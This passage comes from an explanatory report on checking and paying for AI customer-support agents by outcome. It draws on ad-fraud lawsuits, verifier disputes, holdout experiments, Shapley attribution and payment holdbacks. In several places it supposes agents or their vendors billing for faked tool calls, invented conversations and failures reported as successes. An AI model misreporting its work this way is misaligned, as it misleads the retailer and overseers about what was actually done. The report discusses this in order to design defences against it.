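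The third question is the hardest to answer from public evidence. Adalytics wrote that clients' invoices had prompted its study, but the published results use public data and include no invoices. DoubleVerify's corrected count doesn't answer the question either, because an advertiser may still have to claim money back from a publisher. Jay Friedman, chief executive of the ad agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that even refunds don't cover everything the advertiser spent on media and data.

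The retailer should ask its verifier the same three questions. A verifier might correctly flag a refund that the agent never issued, but the vendor might still charge its fee and leave the customer unpaid.

### The lawsuit and the sale to Nielsen

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in 2025, claiming that Adalytics's study falsely conveyed that DoubleVerify's service doesn't work and that its customers routinely pay for ads shown to bots. Adalytics asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*, it argued that DoubleVerify did not dispute the study's central finding that ads from DoubleVerify's customers had gone to bots.

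On April 27, 2026, a federal judge in Maryland let most of the case continue, including the false advertising and defamation claims. The judge dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relations, but DoubleVerify may try to bring it again. At this stage, the judge had to accept DoubleVerify's factual allegations as true. To win on false advertising, DoubleVerify will need evidence that Adalytics published the study to promote its own products, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*.

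The judge also had doubts about DoubleVerify's case. DoubleVerify argued that the ads might have belonged to customers who had not turned on its filter. But Tushnet (2026), in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*, points out that it did not allege that any significant number of customers advertise without the filter. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, DoubleVerify may have to produce records that would help answer the question about billing.

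Shareholders have also sued. In December 2025, one alleged that DoubleVerify's directors and officers had kept the company from disclosing its failures to detect increasingly sophisticated bots (Ruscoe, 2025, *Ad Analytics Co.'s Brass Face Investor Suit Over Bot Traffic*).

The two largest independent verifiers have both been sold. Affiliates of the investment firm Novacap bought IAS for $1.7 billion, and Nielsen, which measures audiences for television and other media, completed its $2.15 billion purchase of DoubleVerify on November 30, 2026. *Nielsen Closes Deal to Buy DoubleVerify* (Kurz, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify will operate independently. But AdExchanger's *Nielsen Is Acquiring DoubleVerify For $2.15 Billion* argues that neither verifier is now truly independent, and that IAS has the better claim to independence because its new owner has no stake in the sale of ads.

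Nielsen's chief executive, Karthik Rao, defended the purchase in AdExchanger's *Nielsen’s The Ref, But Its CEO Says Buying DV Is About Playing*. He said an independent company does not manage ad space and publishes methods that others can audit. By the first test, a verifier that also sold support agents would be a poor choice for the retailer.

### Who pays the verifier

DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand ad views measured. In the third quarter of 2026, platforms and publishers checking their own ad space paid $18.9 million of its $205.6 million in revenue, about 9% (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). Advertisers paid the rest, which should make the company more attentive to them than to the sellers.

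A fee per thousand views gives verifiers no commercial reason to want fewer ads, as an opinion article in The Media Online argues. But this may have little effect on individual verdicts, because DoubleVerify earns its measurement fee whether or not it calls a view valid, and an advertiser with a fixed budget will tend to replace blocked views with others. The bigger concern may be that 57% of DoubleVerify's revenue came from helping advertisers evaluate ads before they buy. If it later measures those same ads and finds many bots, that finding casts doubt on its own advice.

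The retailer can choose a fee that doesn't favour either verdict.

| Fee for the verifier | How the verifier could earn more |
|---|---|
| For each case it approves | Approve false reports |
| For each case it rejects | Reject true reports |
| For each case it checks | Check more cases than necessary, or check them carelessly |
| Fixed amount per month | Do less work |

Either of the last two is acceptable if the retailer tests the verifier's accuracy. In August, FouAnalytics began offering advertisers unlimited verification for a flat $2 million a year. The vendor could pay half the retailer's verification bill, but it shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss the verifier on its own.

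A verifier also has to please the person who renews its contract, and that person may not want bad news. The support manager's bonus depends on the resolution rate, and a marketing manager would have to explain a wasted budget. A former media buyer told AdExchanger that advertisers still pay for bots partly because of "a lack of desire to be educated". The retailer's finance department should hire the verifier and receive its reports directly.

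### What accreditation covers

An accredited company may also sell unaccredited products. The Media Rating Council bases its accreditation on yearly audits by independent accountants, who inspect code, test controls and examine data from live systems. DoubleVerify, IAS and HUMAN all hold its accreditation for detecting bots after an ad has been served. In April 2025, only DoubleVerify and HUMAN of the three also held it for detection before serving. Neither IAS's publisher tool, which produced the 17% and 77% figures, nor DoubleVerify's had been audited.

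The audits cover measurement accuracy, but not a platform's decision to serve an ad or an advertiser's final bill, so accreditation settles only the first of the three questions.

Conflicting accounts of sampling show why it matters which product was audited. One former IAS employee told AdExchanger that the company ran its bot detection on only 50% of traffic, although advertisers pay for checks on all of it. The Media Rating Council wrote that none of the bot detection services it audits uses sampling. Both accounts could be true if the employee was describing an unaudited product. A verifier that samples half the cases can't catch more than about half of the false ones.

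An agent vendor might show the retailer several certificates, and none of them certifies the number of resolved cases on an invoice.

| Certificate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages the AI systems it builds or uses |
| SOC 2 report | An accountant's examination of a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other areas such as accurate processing |
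| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents, including outside tests for invented answers and unsafe tool calls |

A SOC 2 report that covers accurate processing still gives some assurance about the vendor's billing system, and AIUC-1's tests are relevant to how the agent behaves. To check the invoice itself, the retailer could hire an accounting firm to carry out agreed steps each month, such as drawing the random sample and matching claimed refunds to the payment processor's records. The accountants would report what they found, and the contract would determine what the vendor owes.

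### Work for specialists and for staff

Edelman and Brandi studied a similar choice in affiliate marketing. Some merchants hire outside specialists to set and enforce rules for their affiliates, while others leave this to their ordinary marketing staff. The study compared how well the two groups excluded affiliates that broke the rules or otherwise acted against the merchant's interests.

Edelman and Brandi found that outside specialists were better at excluding affiliates that had clearly broken the rules, while in-house staff were better at excluding those whose practices were borderline but still bad for the merchant. They attributed the first result to the specialists' expertise and the second to the staff's better incentives. However, merchants chose which arrangement to use, so the two groups of merchants may have differed in other ways. The study also concerned human affiliates, so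 the pattern may not hold for AI agents.

The explanation seems to fit agent work. Clear violations are similar across buyers, so a specialist can build a tool once and use it for many clients. Borderline cases depend on what a particular retailer wants, which its employees know better than a specialist does.

| Outside verifier | Retailer's own staff |
|---|---|
| Billed refunds with no matching payment | Refunds that policy allows but the customer didn't need |
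| Two fees for one question | Answers that are correct but too vague to help |
| Faked or missing tool calls | Agents that make it tiresome to reach a person |
| Answers that contradict written policy | Questions that the written policy doesn't cover |

### Testing two verifiers on the same claims

The retailer can test a verifier with claims it already knows to be true or false. It collects 100 false claims and 300 true ones. Three monthly audits of 400 answers would supply about 96 false claims and more than enough true ones, and planted cases could supply the remaining false ones. All the figures for this test are illustrative.

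A company testing a verifier shouldn't take all the false claims in the test from cases that its own screening software flagged. Those cases are the easiest for such software to catch, so a verifier using similar software would look better than it is. The true claims should include some that look suspicious, such as one where the customer left one second after the agent answered.

The retailer then mixes the 400 claims into an ordinary monthly file and sends it to two verifiers. Both receive the same evidence, but not the retailer's verdicts or any sign of which claims are part of the test.

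| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected, out of 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True claims rejected, out of 300 | 30 | 6 |
| Share of false claims missed | 10% | 25% |
| Share of true claims wrongly rejected | 10% | 2% |

A would look like the better verifier if the retailer had tested only false claims, as Adalytics tested only bots. A no longer looks better when the retailer applies these rates to its 40,000 billed answers, of which 3,200 are false and 36,800 are true.

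| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 2,880 | 2,400 |
| True claims rejected | 3,680 | 736 |
| Bill after rejections | $33,440 | $36,864 |

The correct bill is $36,800. If the retailer paid according to A's verdicts, it would underpay the vendor by $3,360 overall. With B's, it would overpay by only $64, because B's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. B is the better choice for deciding payment. A might be more useful for finding customers who received wrong answers, as long as employees review its rejections before anyone withholds a fee.

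The measured rates are uncertain. B wrongly rejected 6 of 300 true claims, or 2%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%. Across the month, B might therefore reject from about 150 to 1,300 true claims.

Testing both verifiers on the same claims makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, of the 100 false claims, both caught 70, only A caught 20, only B caught 5, and both missed 5. If they were equally good at catching false claims, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance only about once in 250 tests. Both may have missed the last five because they use the same language model. Where both disagree with the retailer's own verdict, the retailer should check the case again, because its own verdict may be wrong.

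The retailer should also send some claims twice, a few days apart and under different case numbers. IAS's tool gave both possible labels within a single page visit, and a verifier that gives different verdicts on identical evidence can't be a reliable basis for payment. After each real invoice, the retailer should check a sample of rejected claims against the vendor's credit note. If the verifier rejects 100 claims and the vendor cancels only 60 fees, better detection won't recover the other 40 fees.

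These checks require access to the underlying data. Adalytics noted that some advertisers don't receive detailed enough records to work out how much they paid for ads shown to bots. DoubleVerify couldn't check ten of the disputed examples because it had already deleted the data. The retailer's contract should therefore require the verifier to supply the job number, the evidence it examined, its verdict, the reason for the verdict, and the software version it used for every case. The verifier should keep these records until the deadline for disputing the invoice passes, and longer for any case still in dispute. The retailer should test the verifier again whenever the verifier changes its software or the vendor changes its model.

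## Measuring what the agent added and who earned the credit

A verifier can confirm that a customer got the right answer about a return, but can't tell whether the customer would have found it on the retailer's help page anyway. A result is incremental if it would not have happened without the paid party. A vendor can truthfully bill for 60,000 resolved cases even if far fewer were incremental. If several agents, or an agent and an employee, worked on the same case, the retailer also has to decide who gets the fee. Advertisers have both problems, and their usual rule for assigning credit handles both badly.

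### How the last click takes the credit

Last-click attribution gives the whole payment to whoever owns the last ad or link the customer clicked before buying. Suppose a customer watches a review of $200 headphones, clicks the reviewer's link and puts a pair in the basket. At checkout, the customer looks for a discount code, clicks a link on a coupon site, and pays. At a 5% commission, the coupon site gets $10 and the reviewer gets nothing.

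The rule is easy to apply, because the shop reads just one tracking code at the checkout. But the shop pays whichever company got the last click, and the easiest way to be last is to reach people just before the checkout, when they have already decided to buy. A company that reports its own clicks can get paid without showing an ad, by reporting a click shortly before a sale that was coming anyway.

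### Installs that Uber might have got for free

Uber accused Phunware, a mobile advertising company, of doing this on a large scale. Uber's agency, Fetch, had hired Phunware and other ad networks to get people to install the Uber app. Uber said Phunware used click flooding, in which a network reports huge numbers of clicks that nobody made. Some of the supposed clickers install the app anyway, and the network gets the credit, much as eBay's affiliates did by planting cookies.

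According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that two Phunware employees had investigated and found that "most of" the installs credited to Phunware were fraudulent. Uber also alleged that Phunware sent people to the app store without a click and faked its reports of where the ads ran. Uber put its loss at $17 million.

The best evidence that Uber was paying for installs it would have had anyway comes from its separate lawsuit against five other networks. According to AdExchanger's report on the complaint, Uber suspended its paid campaign in March 2017, and total installs did not drop substantially. Installs credited to mobile ads fell, but organic installs, which are not credited to any ad, rose by almost the same number.

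Suppose an app gets 10,000 installs a day, and its maker pays $2 for each of the 4,000 credited to ads. The maker stops the ads, and installs fall to 9,800 a day, all of them organic. The ads were adding 200 installs a day, not 4,000, so each added install cost $40.

Uber's pause had no comparison group that kept seeing the ads, so it was not a controlled experiment. If demand for the app had risen that month for some other reason, the rise could have hidden a loss of installs from useful ads. The two are unlikely to have canceled out almost exactly, but the pause still can't show which network took the credit or whether it cheated, since a network can honestly show ads to people who were about to install the app.

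Another figure in the complaint is harder to explain innocently. YouAppi, one of the five networks, reported 55,430 clicks a day on Uber ads in a flashlight app with 54,735 daily users, an average of about one click per user per day.

No court ruled on whether these allegations were true in the two disputes whose outcomes are shown here.

| Defendant | What Uber alleged | What the defendant admitted | What the court decided |
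|---|---|---|---|
| Phunware | Click flooding, redirects and faked reports | Nothing, but it settled for $6 million | It struck out Phunware's claim and defence as a sanction |
| Taptica, one of the five networks | Fake, unseen or fraudulent ads | Nothing, but its parent company settled for $1.7 million | It made no finding of wrongdoing |

Phunware had sued first, over unpaid invoices. Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020) records that on August 12, 2020, the court struck Phunware's complaint and its answer to Uber's claims. The law firm Reed Smith, which represented Uber, says the court did this because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including a whistleblower's files and the logs of where it had placed Uber's ads. The firm also says the court then entered a default judgment, which the settlement doesn't mention.

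Both sides denied wrongdoing when they settled that October. Phunware agreed to pay $4.5 million, and its insurers agreed to pay $1.5 million. The company said in its *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, that it intended to take new legal action to recover its share and more than $2 million in costs. Taptica's parent settled two months later, according to Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020). According to Marketing Dive, Uber had also sued Fetch in federal court but dropped that case, saying it would pursue related claims in a state court.

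### Who was owed the commissions that Honey took

Online creators suing PayPal allege that its coupon extension, Honey, took credit for sales they had brought in. They say that when a shopper clicks Honey's pop-up at checkout, Honey opens a hidden tab for a couple of seconds and replaces the creator's tracking code with PayPal's. They allege that until at least December 2024 this happened even if Honey found no coupon, and even if the shopper clicked only to dismiss the pop-up.

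Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed their complaint on November 21, 2025, but allowed them to amend it. She dismissed it because it did not establish that the creators "were in fact entitled to those commissions" under their contracts with merchants, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025). The creators had argued that they sent the shoppers, but hadn't described any contract terms. Freeman also agreed with PayPal that any loss came from the last-click system, which PayPal doesn't control.

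In January 2026, the creators supplied the terms. Dell, for example, pays for "the last link to the Dell Site that a visitor uses" in a session that ends in a sale. The creators also described two test purchases by an expert. In the first, the expert clicked a Dell link from a creator called Justin Tech Tips and bought something without using Honey, and the creator received a commission. The second was identical except that the expert used Honey, and the creator received nothing.

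On June 22, 2026, Freeman let every claim proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in the order that the contract terms made it plausible that the creators were owed the money. PayPal objected that many purchases would never have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. Freeman replied that this might well be true but would affect the damages, not whether each creator had lost at least one commission.

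The test purchases don't answer PayPal's objection about incremental results. The expert was going to buy both times, so the tests show where the commission went but not whether coupons persuade other shoppers to buy. If the case reaches damages, someone will have to estimate that effect.

PPC Land reported that the two sides were exchanging evidence by August. It also reported that MegaLag, the journalist who first investigated Honey, claimed the extension logged each decision about whether to stand down, along with the creator's original link. If PayPal kept those logs, they could show which individual commissions were diverted.

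Three affiliate networks had already acted under their own rules in January. Rakuten Advertising expelled Honey, Impact.com suspended Honey's account, and Awin said it had confirmed breaches of its policies and suspended payments. Rakuten let Honey back in by May, after Honey adopted software for following the stand-down rule. These networks earn money from the extensions they police.

The creators' case is one of several about shopping extensions, and different judges have reached different results.

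| Case | Who sued | Judge or court | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wendover v. PayPal* | Creators | Freeman, Northern California | All claims proceeding since June 2026 |
| *Campbell v. Honey Science* | UK shoppers | P. Casey Pitts, Northern California | Dismissed in June 2026, under appeal |
| *White v. PayPal* | Shoppers | Pitts, Northern California | Pending in June 2026 |
| Capital One case | Creators | Anthony Trenga, Eastern Virginia | Settled in September 2025 |
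| RetailMeNot case | Creators | Southern New York | One claim proceeding since March 2026 |

The UK shoppers complained that Honey had falsely promised the best discounts, and asked for the commissions as restitution. According to *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026), Pitts held that they hadn't connected those commissions to any loss of their own. The shoppers appealed in July (MediaPost, *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit*, 2026). In another shoppers' case, apparently *White*, Pitts refused to order arbitration and let most of the case continue (Daily Journal, *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser*, 2026).

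In the RetailMeNot case, only the claim that the company interfered with creators' contracts survives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Narrows Browser Extension Lawsuit by Content Creators* (2026). The others failed for several reasons. One, according to internetcases, was that the creators hadn't shown unauthorised access to a computer. Judge Freeman allowed a similar computer claim against PayPal, partly because Honey allegedly replaced the codes even when shoppers only dismissed it.

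The creators' argument that they had brought in the sales failed until they could point to a contract that paid them for doing so. The retailer would also be bound by its contract, which pays for an answered question whether or not the customer could have found the answer alone. It can't withhold fees because some answers were unnecessary, but it can measure how many were and negotiate a different price.

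### What eBay learned by turning its ads off

The retailer can measure this with a randomised holdout, which means withholding the service from a random group and comparing that group's results with everyone else's. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the service.

eBay, which had already paid affiliates for sales they didn't cause, ran experiments on its search ads in 2012. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis reported them in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). eBay first stopped paying for ads that appeared when someone searched for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links in the search results. eBay had been paying for visits from people who were looking for eBay.

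To test ads on searches that didn't include its name, eBay stopped running them on Google for 60 days in randomly chosen regions covering about 30% of its US traffic. Sales in those regions barely differed from sales in regions where the ads continued. The researchers estimated a return of −63%, a loss of 63 cents on each dollar spent, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%.

Comparing sales with ad spending, without an experiment, had implied a very different return of more than 4,100%. The estimate was still more than 1,600% after adjusting for region and date. People search more when they already want to buy, so ad clicks and sales rise together even if the ads have no effect.

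The ads influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, who would have bought anyway. A little-known shop might get much more from the same ads, since few people would look for it by name.

### What 60,000 resolutions added

An AI agent for customer support could have the same problem as eBay's ads, because the questions it answers most reliably may be the ones customers could most easily answer themselves. The retailer can test for this by giving a random group of customers its old help page, with a button for contacting staff, instead of the agent. The figures for this experiment are illustrative.

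With the agent on, 60% of conversations end without a human, compared with 35% in the holdout group. In both groups, a conversation doesn't count as ending without a human if the customer asks for a person and gives up waiting. For every 100,000 conversations, the agent therefore adds 25,000 resolutions, and the $60,000 fee comes to $2.40 per added resolution.

This may still be a good price. If a conversation takes an employee eight minutes at $30 an hour, each one costs $4.00, so the agent saves $100,000 of staff time for $60,000. But a vendor that assumed all 60,000 customers would otherwise have gone to staff would claim to have saved $240,000.

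The average can hide big differences between types of case. Suppose customers choose from a menu before the system assigns them to a group.

| Customer's choice | Ends without a human, agent on | Ends without a human, help page only | Added by the agent | Fee per added resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an order or payment | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | $1.11 |
| Ask a question | 40,000 | 33,000 | 7,000 | $5.71 |
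| Total | 60,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 | $2.40 |

A help page can't issue a refund, so nearly all the changes the agent makes count as added. Most people with a question could have found the answer themselves, and each answer the agent does add costs $5.71, more than having staff give it. The retailer could offer up to $0.70 per billed answer without losing money on it. It might pay more if customers value getting an answer in ten seconds instead of searching for five minutes.

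In either group, a customer's silence doesn't prove that the problem was solved, since some customers give up on the help page. The retailer should therefore also compare how many customers come back. If 48,000 of the 60,000 don't return within seven days, compared with 30,000 of the 35,000, the agent adds 18,000 lasting resolutions at $3.33 each.

### When the effect is too small to measure

Running a large enough experiment is not always practical. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao examined 25 large field experiments on digital ads, most of which reached millions of people. In half of them, the confidence interval on the return was wider than about 100 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a good investment from a bad one. An ad is cheap per person, so a tiny effect can pay for it, but such an effect is hard to detect because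 people's spending varies enormously. They found that an informative experiment could easily need more than ten million person-weeks of data.

A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

*n* = 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (how much it varies between people) and δ is the effect to detect. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

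| What the retailer wants to detect | σ | δ | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% instead of 35% end without a human | 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 |
| A new version resolves 61% instead of 60% | 0.49 | 0.01 | about 38,400 |
| Customers spend 5% more than $10 a month | $100 | $0.50 | 640,000 |

The objection is therefore strong for the effect on sales, because measuring it would take more than a year of the retailer's conversations, even if each came from a different customer. If a vendor claims its agent increases customer loyalty, the retailer probably can't check the claim cheaply and shouldn't pay extra for the supposed benefit. But the main effect on support work is so large that the retailer can measure it with a small holdout.

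### The cost and fairness of a holdout

A holdout of 5,000 conversations a month, or 5%, would measure the 25-point difference to within about 1.4 points. That puts the cost of an added resolution between about $2.28 and $2.54. Staff would handle about 1,250 more conversations, costing $5,000, but the retailer would save $3,000 in fees, for a net cost of $2,000 for the month. The retailer doesn't need to repeat the experiment every month.

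Customers in the holdout wait longer without having agreed to it. The retailer can reduce the harm by keeping staff available to them and exempting urgent cases, such as a suspected stolen card, but the result then doesn't apply to the exempted cases. If the agent hasn't launched yet, the retailer can introduce it to customers in random order and use those who don't have it yet as the holdout.

The vendor has reasons to object too. It loses about $3,000 in fees, and the retailer could distort the comparison. For example, hiding the staff button from the holdout group would raise the share that ends without a human and make the agent look less useful. The contract should cap the size of the holdout and require the same access to staff in both groups.

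The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a group. Otherwise, the same person could get the agent on Monday and the help page on Tuesday, and nobody could tell which one had solved the problem. If the retailer assigns customers before they contact support, it can also see whether having an agent leads people to ask more questions. An agent that is pleasant to use might attract 10,000 extra conversations a month, and the retailer might pay for most of them without any reduction in its staff's work.

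Everyone assigned to the agent has to stay in that group for the analysis, including customers who immediately demand to speak to a person. If the retailer left those customers out, it would be comparing customers more willing to use the agent with everyone in the holdout.

### Dividing one fee between two agents

A holdout measures what the whole service adds, but more than one company may have provided it. Suppose one vendor's agent, A, looks up orders and policies, and another vendor's agent, B, writes to the customer. The figures are again illustrative. Per 100,000 conversations, A alone would add 10,000 resolutions by sending its findings in a standard message, and B alone would add 5,000 by giving general advice. Together they add 25,000 for the same $60,000.

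The simplest rule is last-touch, the equivalent of last-click attribution. B always writes the final message, so it gets all the credit. A's vendor would soon want its agent to write to customers too, perhaps to ask whether the answer had helped. The rule would also credit an agent that sends a cheerful closing message after an employee has sorted out a refund.

Fixed shares avoid this race. If the contract gives each vendor half, neither gains from writing last. But a vendor also gains little from improving its agent, because half of any extra income goes to the other vendor, and a vendor whose agent added nothing would still get $30,000.

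The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides credit according to what each agent adds. An agent's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the work, taken over every order in which the agents could join.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| B joins first | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Average | 15,000 | 10,000 |

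A therefore gets 15/25 of the fee, or $36,000, and B gets $24,000. An agent that never added anything would get nothing, and the order in which the agents write to the customer does not affect the split.

To get these numbers, the retailer has to run four randomly assigned groups: one with neither agent, one with A alone, one with B alone, and one with both. Each extra agent doubles the number of groups, so five agents need 32. The retailer also has to repeat the experiment when a vendor changes its model.

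A vendor can also profit by splitting its agent. Suppose two vendors' agents produce $60,000 worth of work together and nothing alone, so each gets $30,000. If one vendor divides its agent into two programs and both are essential, the method counts three agents and gives each $20,000, so that vendor collects $40,000 for the same work. To prevent this, the contract would have to count vendors instead of programs.

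When an agent hands a case to an employee, the retailer needs to know how much work the agent saved. It doesn't need to divide a fee between them, because it pays the employee's wages either way. To measure the saving, it could pass on the agent's notes in a random half of the cases that go to staff. If the notes cut the average handling time from eight minutes to six, they save $1.00 of staff time per case, and the retailer should pay no more than that for a handoff if saved staff time is the only benefit counted.

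When several vendors are involved, the most practical arrangement is usually for the retailer to pay one contractor for the result and let that contractor decide how to pay the others. The contractor can see how its suppliers' agents work together, and it loses money if one of them is useless. The retailer then needs only one holdout, for the whole service.

Uber hired a single agency, which hired ad networks, which apparently bought from publishers that Uber couldn't identify. In its suit against the five networks, Uber listed roughly 100 defendants as unknown. A single contractor protects the retailer only if the contract makes the contractor liable for its suppliers' false reports, requires it to name those suppliers, and gives the retailer access to their logs.

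## Setting payment delays, refunds and dispute rules

If the retailer finds 3,000 false cases before it pays an invoice, it can pay $3,000 less. If it finds them afterwards, it has to recover the money from a vendor that may dispute the finding or have already spent the money. Delaying payment makes the retailer's checks more useful, but it also lets the retailer hold on to fees the vendor has earned, so the contract has to protect both sides. The retailer's figures below are illustrative.

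### Edelman's case for paying late

In the 2000s, a merchant that caught an affiliate cheating usually expelled it and withheld the current month's commission, but wrote off whatever it had already paid. Edelman pointed out in *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* (March 2008) that, on these terms, an affiliate had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. Fines and lawsuits are little use against partners who are "judgment-proof", which Pommey defines in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* as having too little wealth to pay the penalties.

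Edelman proposed paying affiliates later, which gives the merchant more time to notice fraud and lets it withhold more money from a cheat it catches. Suppose a cheat claims $1,000 a month in false commissions and the merchant catches the fraud at the end of the third month. If the merchant pays at the end of each month, the cheat keeps $2,000 and loses $1,000. If the merchant pays three months late, the cheat loses all $3,000.

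Honest affiliates have to wait too, so Edelman proposes that merchants pay them a bonus. Suppose an honest affiliate borrows at 12% a year and the merchant at 6%. Delaying a $10,000 payment by two months costs the affiliate $200 and saves the merchant $100. The merchant can pay a $200 bonus and still gain if the delay prevents more than $100 of fraud.

Edelman (2009), in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, models delayed payment as a way to screen partners. The merchant can't tell rogue partners from honest ones at the start and discovers the rogues only by chance and over time, so it looks for a delay that makes cheating unprofitable but still attracts honest partners. The right delay depends on the share of rogue partners, the speed of detection and how impatient each side is for its money.

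Edelman estimated that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of fraud by delaying payments, without lowering its profit. Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud* adds that the delay would have been two to four months and that the network had 4,357 affiliates in 2007.

The 71% figure was calculated for one network, not measured in a trial. The calculation assumes that cheats weigh costs against likely income, and that honest affiliates will accept a bonus instead of leaving. Chief Marketer's columnist, a former sales director at an affiliate network, doubted the second assumption, arguing that affiliates had little loyalty and would move to whichever network paid sooner. But payment terms already varied widely. In Edelman's 2008 list, Amazon paid about 60 days after the end of the month, Google's AdSense about 30 days after, and LinkShare every week.

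### Whom a delay deters

Edelman gave an example in which a merchant has a 50% chance of catching a cheat within one month and an 80% chance within three. If a caught cheat loses only its unpaid commissions, $1,000 of false commissions earns it an average of $500 when the merchant delays payment by one month and $200 when the delay is three months. The cheat has to spend money before it can earn these commissions, for example on traffic from a company whose software forces ads onto people's computers.

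| Cost of producing $1,000 in false commissions | Average profit, one-month delay | Average profit, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | −$100 | −$400 |
| $300 | $200 | −$100 |
| $100 | $400 | $100 |
| $50 | $450 | $150 |

The one-month delay deters only cheats whose costs exceed 50% of their false revenue, and the three-month delay deters only those whose costs exceed 20%. Edelman acknowledged that cheats with unusually high profit margins are especially hard to deter. Longer delays may also bring diminishing returns. If the merchant had a 50% chance of catching each remaining cheat every month, it would catch 87.5% of them in three months. Edelman's lower figure of 80% makes sense if frauds that survive the first month are better hidden.

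Faking agent work can cost less than any of this. An invented support conversation costs $0.05 to produce for a $1.00 fee, which puts it in the table's last row. Reporting a failure as a success costs the vendor nothing extra, so it would still earn the vendor 20 cents on average even after three months. The retailer therefore needs to charge a penalty on top of the lost fee, as the break-even condition implies. The delay then helps mainly because the retailer still holds money from which it can deduct the penalty.

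Unlike a rogue affiliate, an agent vendor also does mostly real work. With a three-month delay, the retailer would be holding $180,000. If the vendor forfeited all of it over some false refunds, it would also lose payment for about 57,000 real resolutions a month. A careful vendor would refuse such a clause or charge heavily for the risk.

### Six ways to put money at risk

The table compares six tools and assumes that a start-up borrows at 15% a year.

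| Tool | Example | Vendors it suits | Cost to an honest start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdback | Pay 15% of each invoice a month after the rest | Those with a short record | About $113 a month in interest |
| Clawback | Pay in full, then reclaim fees for false cases | Those with assets or a long contract | Nothing at first, but it may have to repay money it has spent on wages |
| Deposit | Vendor puts $20,000 in a jointly controlled account | Those with investors' money but no record | $3,000 a year, and it has to find the $20,000 before it earns anything |
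| Cap on billable volume | Bill at most 10,000 cases a month at first | Untested ones | Up to $50,000 a month in fees |
| Termination | End the contract after two bad audits | Those that depend on renewals | It may lose its largest customer over one faulty update |
| Faster payment for a good record | Drop the holdback after six good audits | Those with a reputation to protect | It pays for the delay while older rivals don't |

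A holdback on part of the invoice costs the start-up much less than a long delay on all of it. Waiting three months for everything would cost the start-up $2,250 a month in interest, and the retailer would have to raise the fee it pays by nearly four cents to compensate. *Only Time Will Tell*, by Inderst and Opp, found that the best contract needs at most two payment dates if the person waiting is impatient but indifferent to risk. A start-up is rarely indifferent to risk, but the result suggests the retailer would gain little from a long series of payments.

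Terminating a vendor does little if it can return. Edelman (2012) warned merchants in *Affiliate Marketing Abuses* about affiliates that register again under a new name. An agent vendor can't do this as easily, but a reseller could offer the same agent under another brand. The retailer should ask who makes the agent and which model it runs on.

Faster payment should be a reward for accurate reporting. In 2008, the ad network Clickbooth paid affiliates weekly if they earned more than $5,000 a week, and CPA Empire set its threshold at $1,000. These rules meant that the affiliates who reported the most sales were paid soonest, including any who had faked them. Edelman recommended delaying payments to new or suspicious partners instead.

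### Uber's unpaid invoices

A buyer that controls payment can allege fraud to get out of a bill. A Chief Marketer columnist asked what would stop advertisers from calling good sales leads fraudulent when they were short of money. Fetch, the agency that hired ad networks for Uber, accused Uber of something similar. Its chief executive, James Connelly, said in Marketing-Interactive's *Dentsu-owned Fetch CEO shoots back* that Uber had raised concerns about fraud only after months of not paying. By then, Uber had stopped paying for work by more than 50 small suppliers.

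In January 2018, Fetch sued Uber over more than $19.7 million in unpaid invoices from 2017, according to Reuters' *Uber is sued over payment for mobile ads it called fraudulent* (2018). Uber alleged that Fetch had claimed credit for downloads that involved no ad click, and that Fetch's failure to stop fraud had contributed to at least $50 million in damages.

Uber and Fetch disagreed about who was responsible for catching the fraud. Fetch asked the court to declare that it had no duty to police its suppliers and that Uber had no basis for withholding payment, according to Legal Newsline's *Fetch Media LTD alleges Uber has failed to pay*. In court papers quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Fetch countersues Uber after being accused of click fraud in mobile ads*, Fetch said the companies had discussed paying it more in late 2016 to take on part of this work, but never signed the change.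 Fetch also said that Uber had given it a perfect score and the maximum bonus for the second half of that year. A federal judge paused the case because it duplicated one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *More Uber Disputes*, so the ruling didn't settle who owed what.

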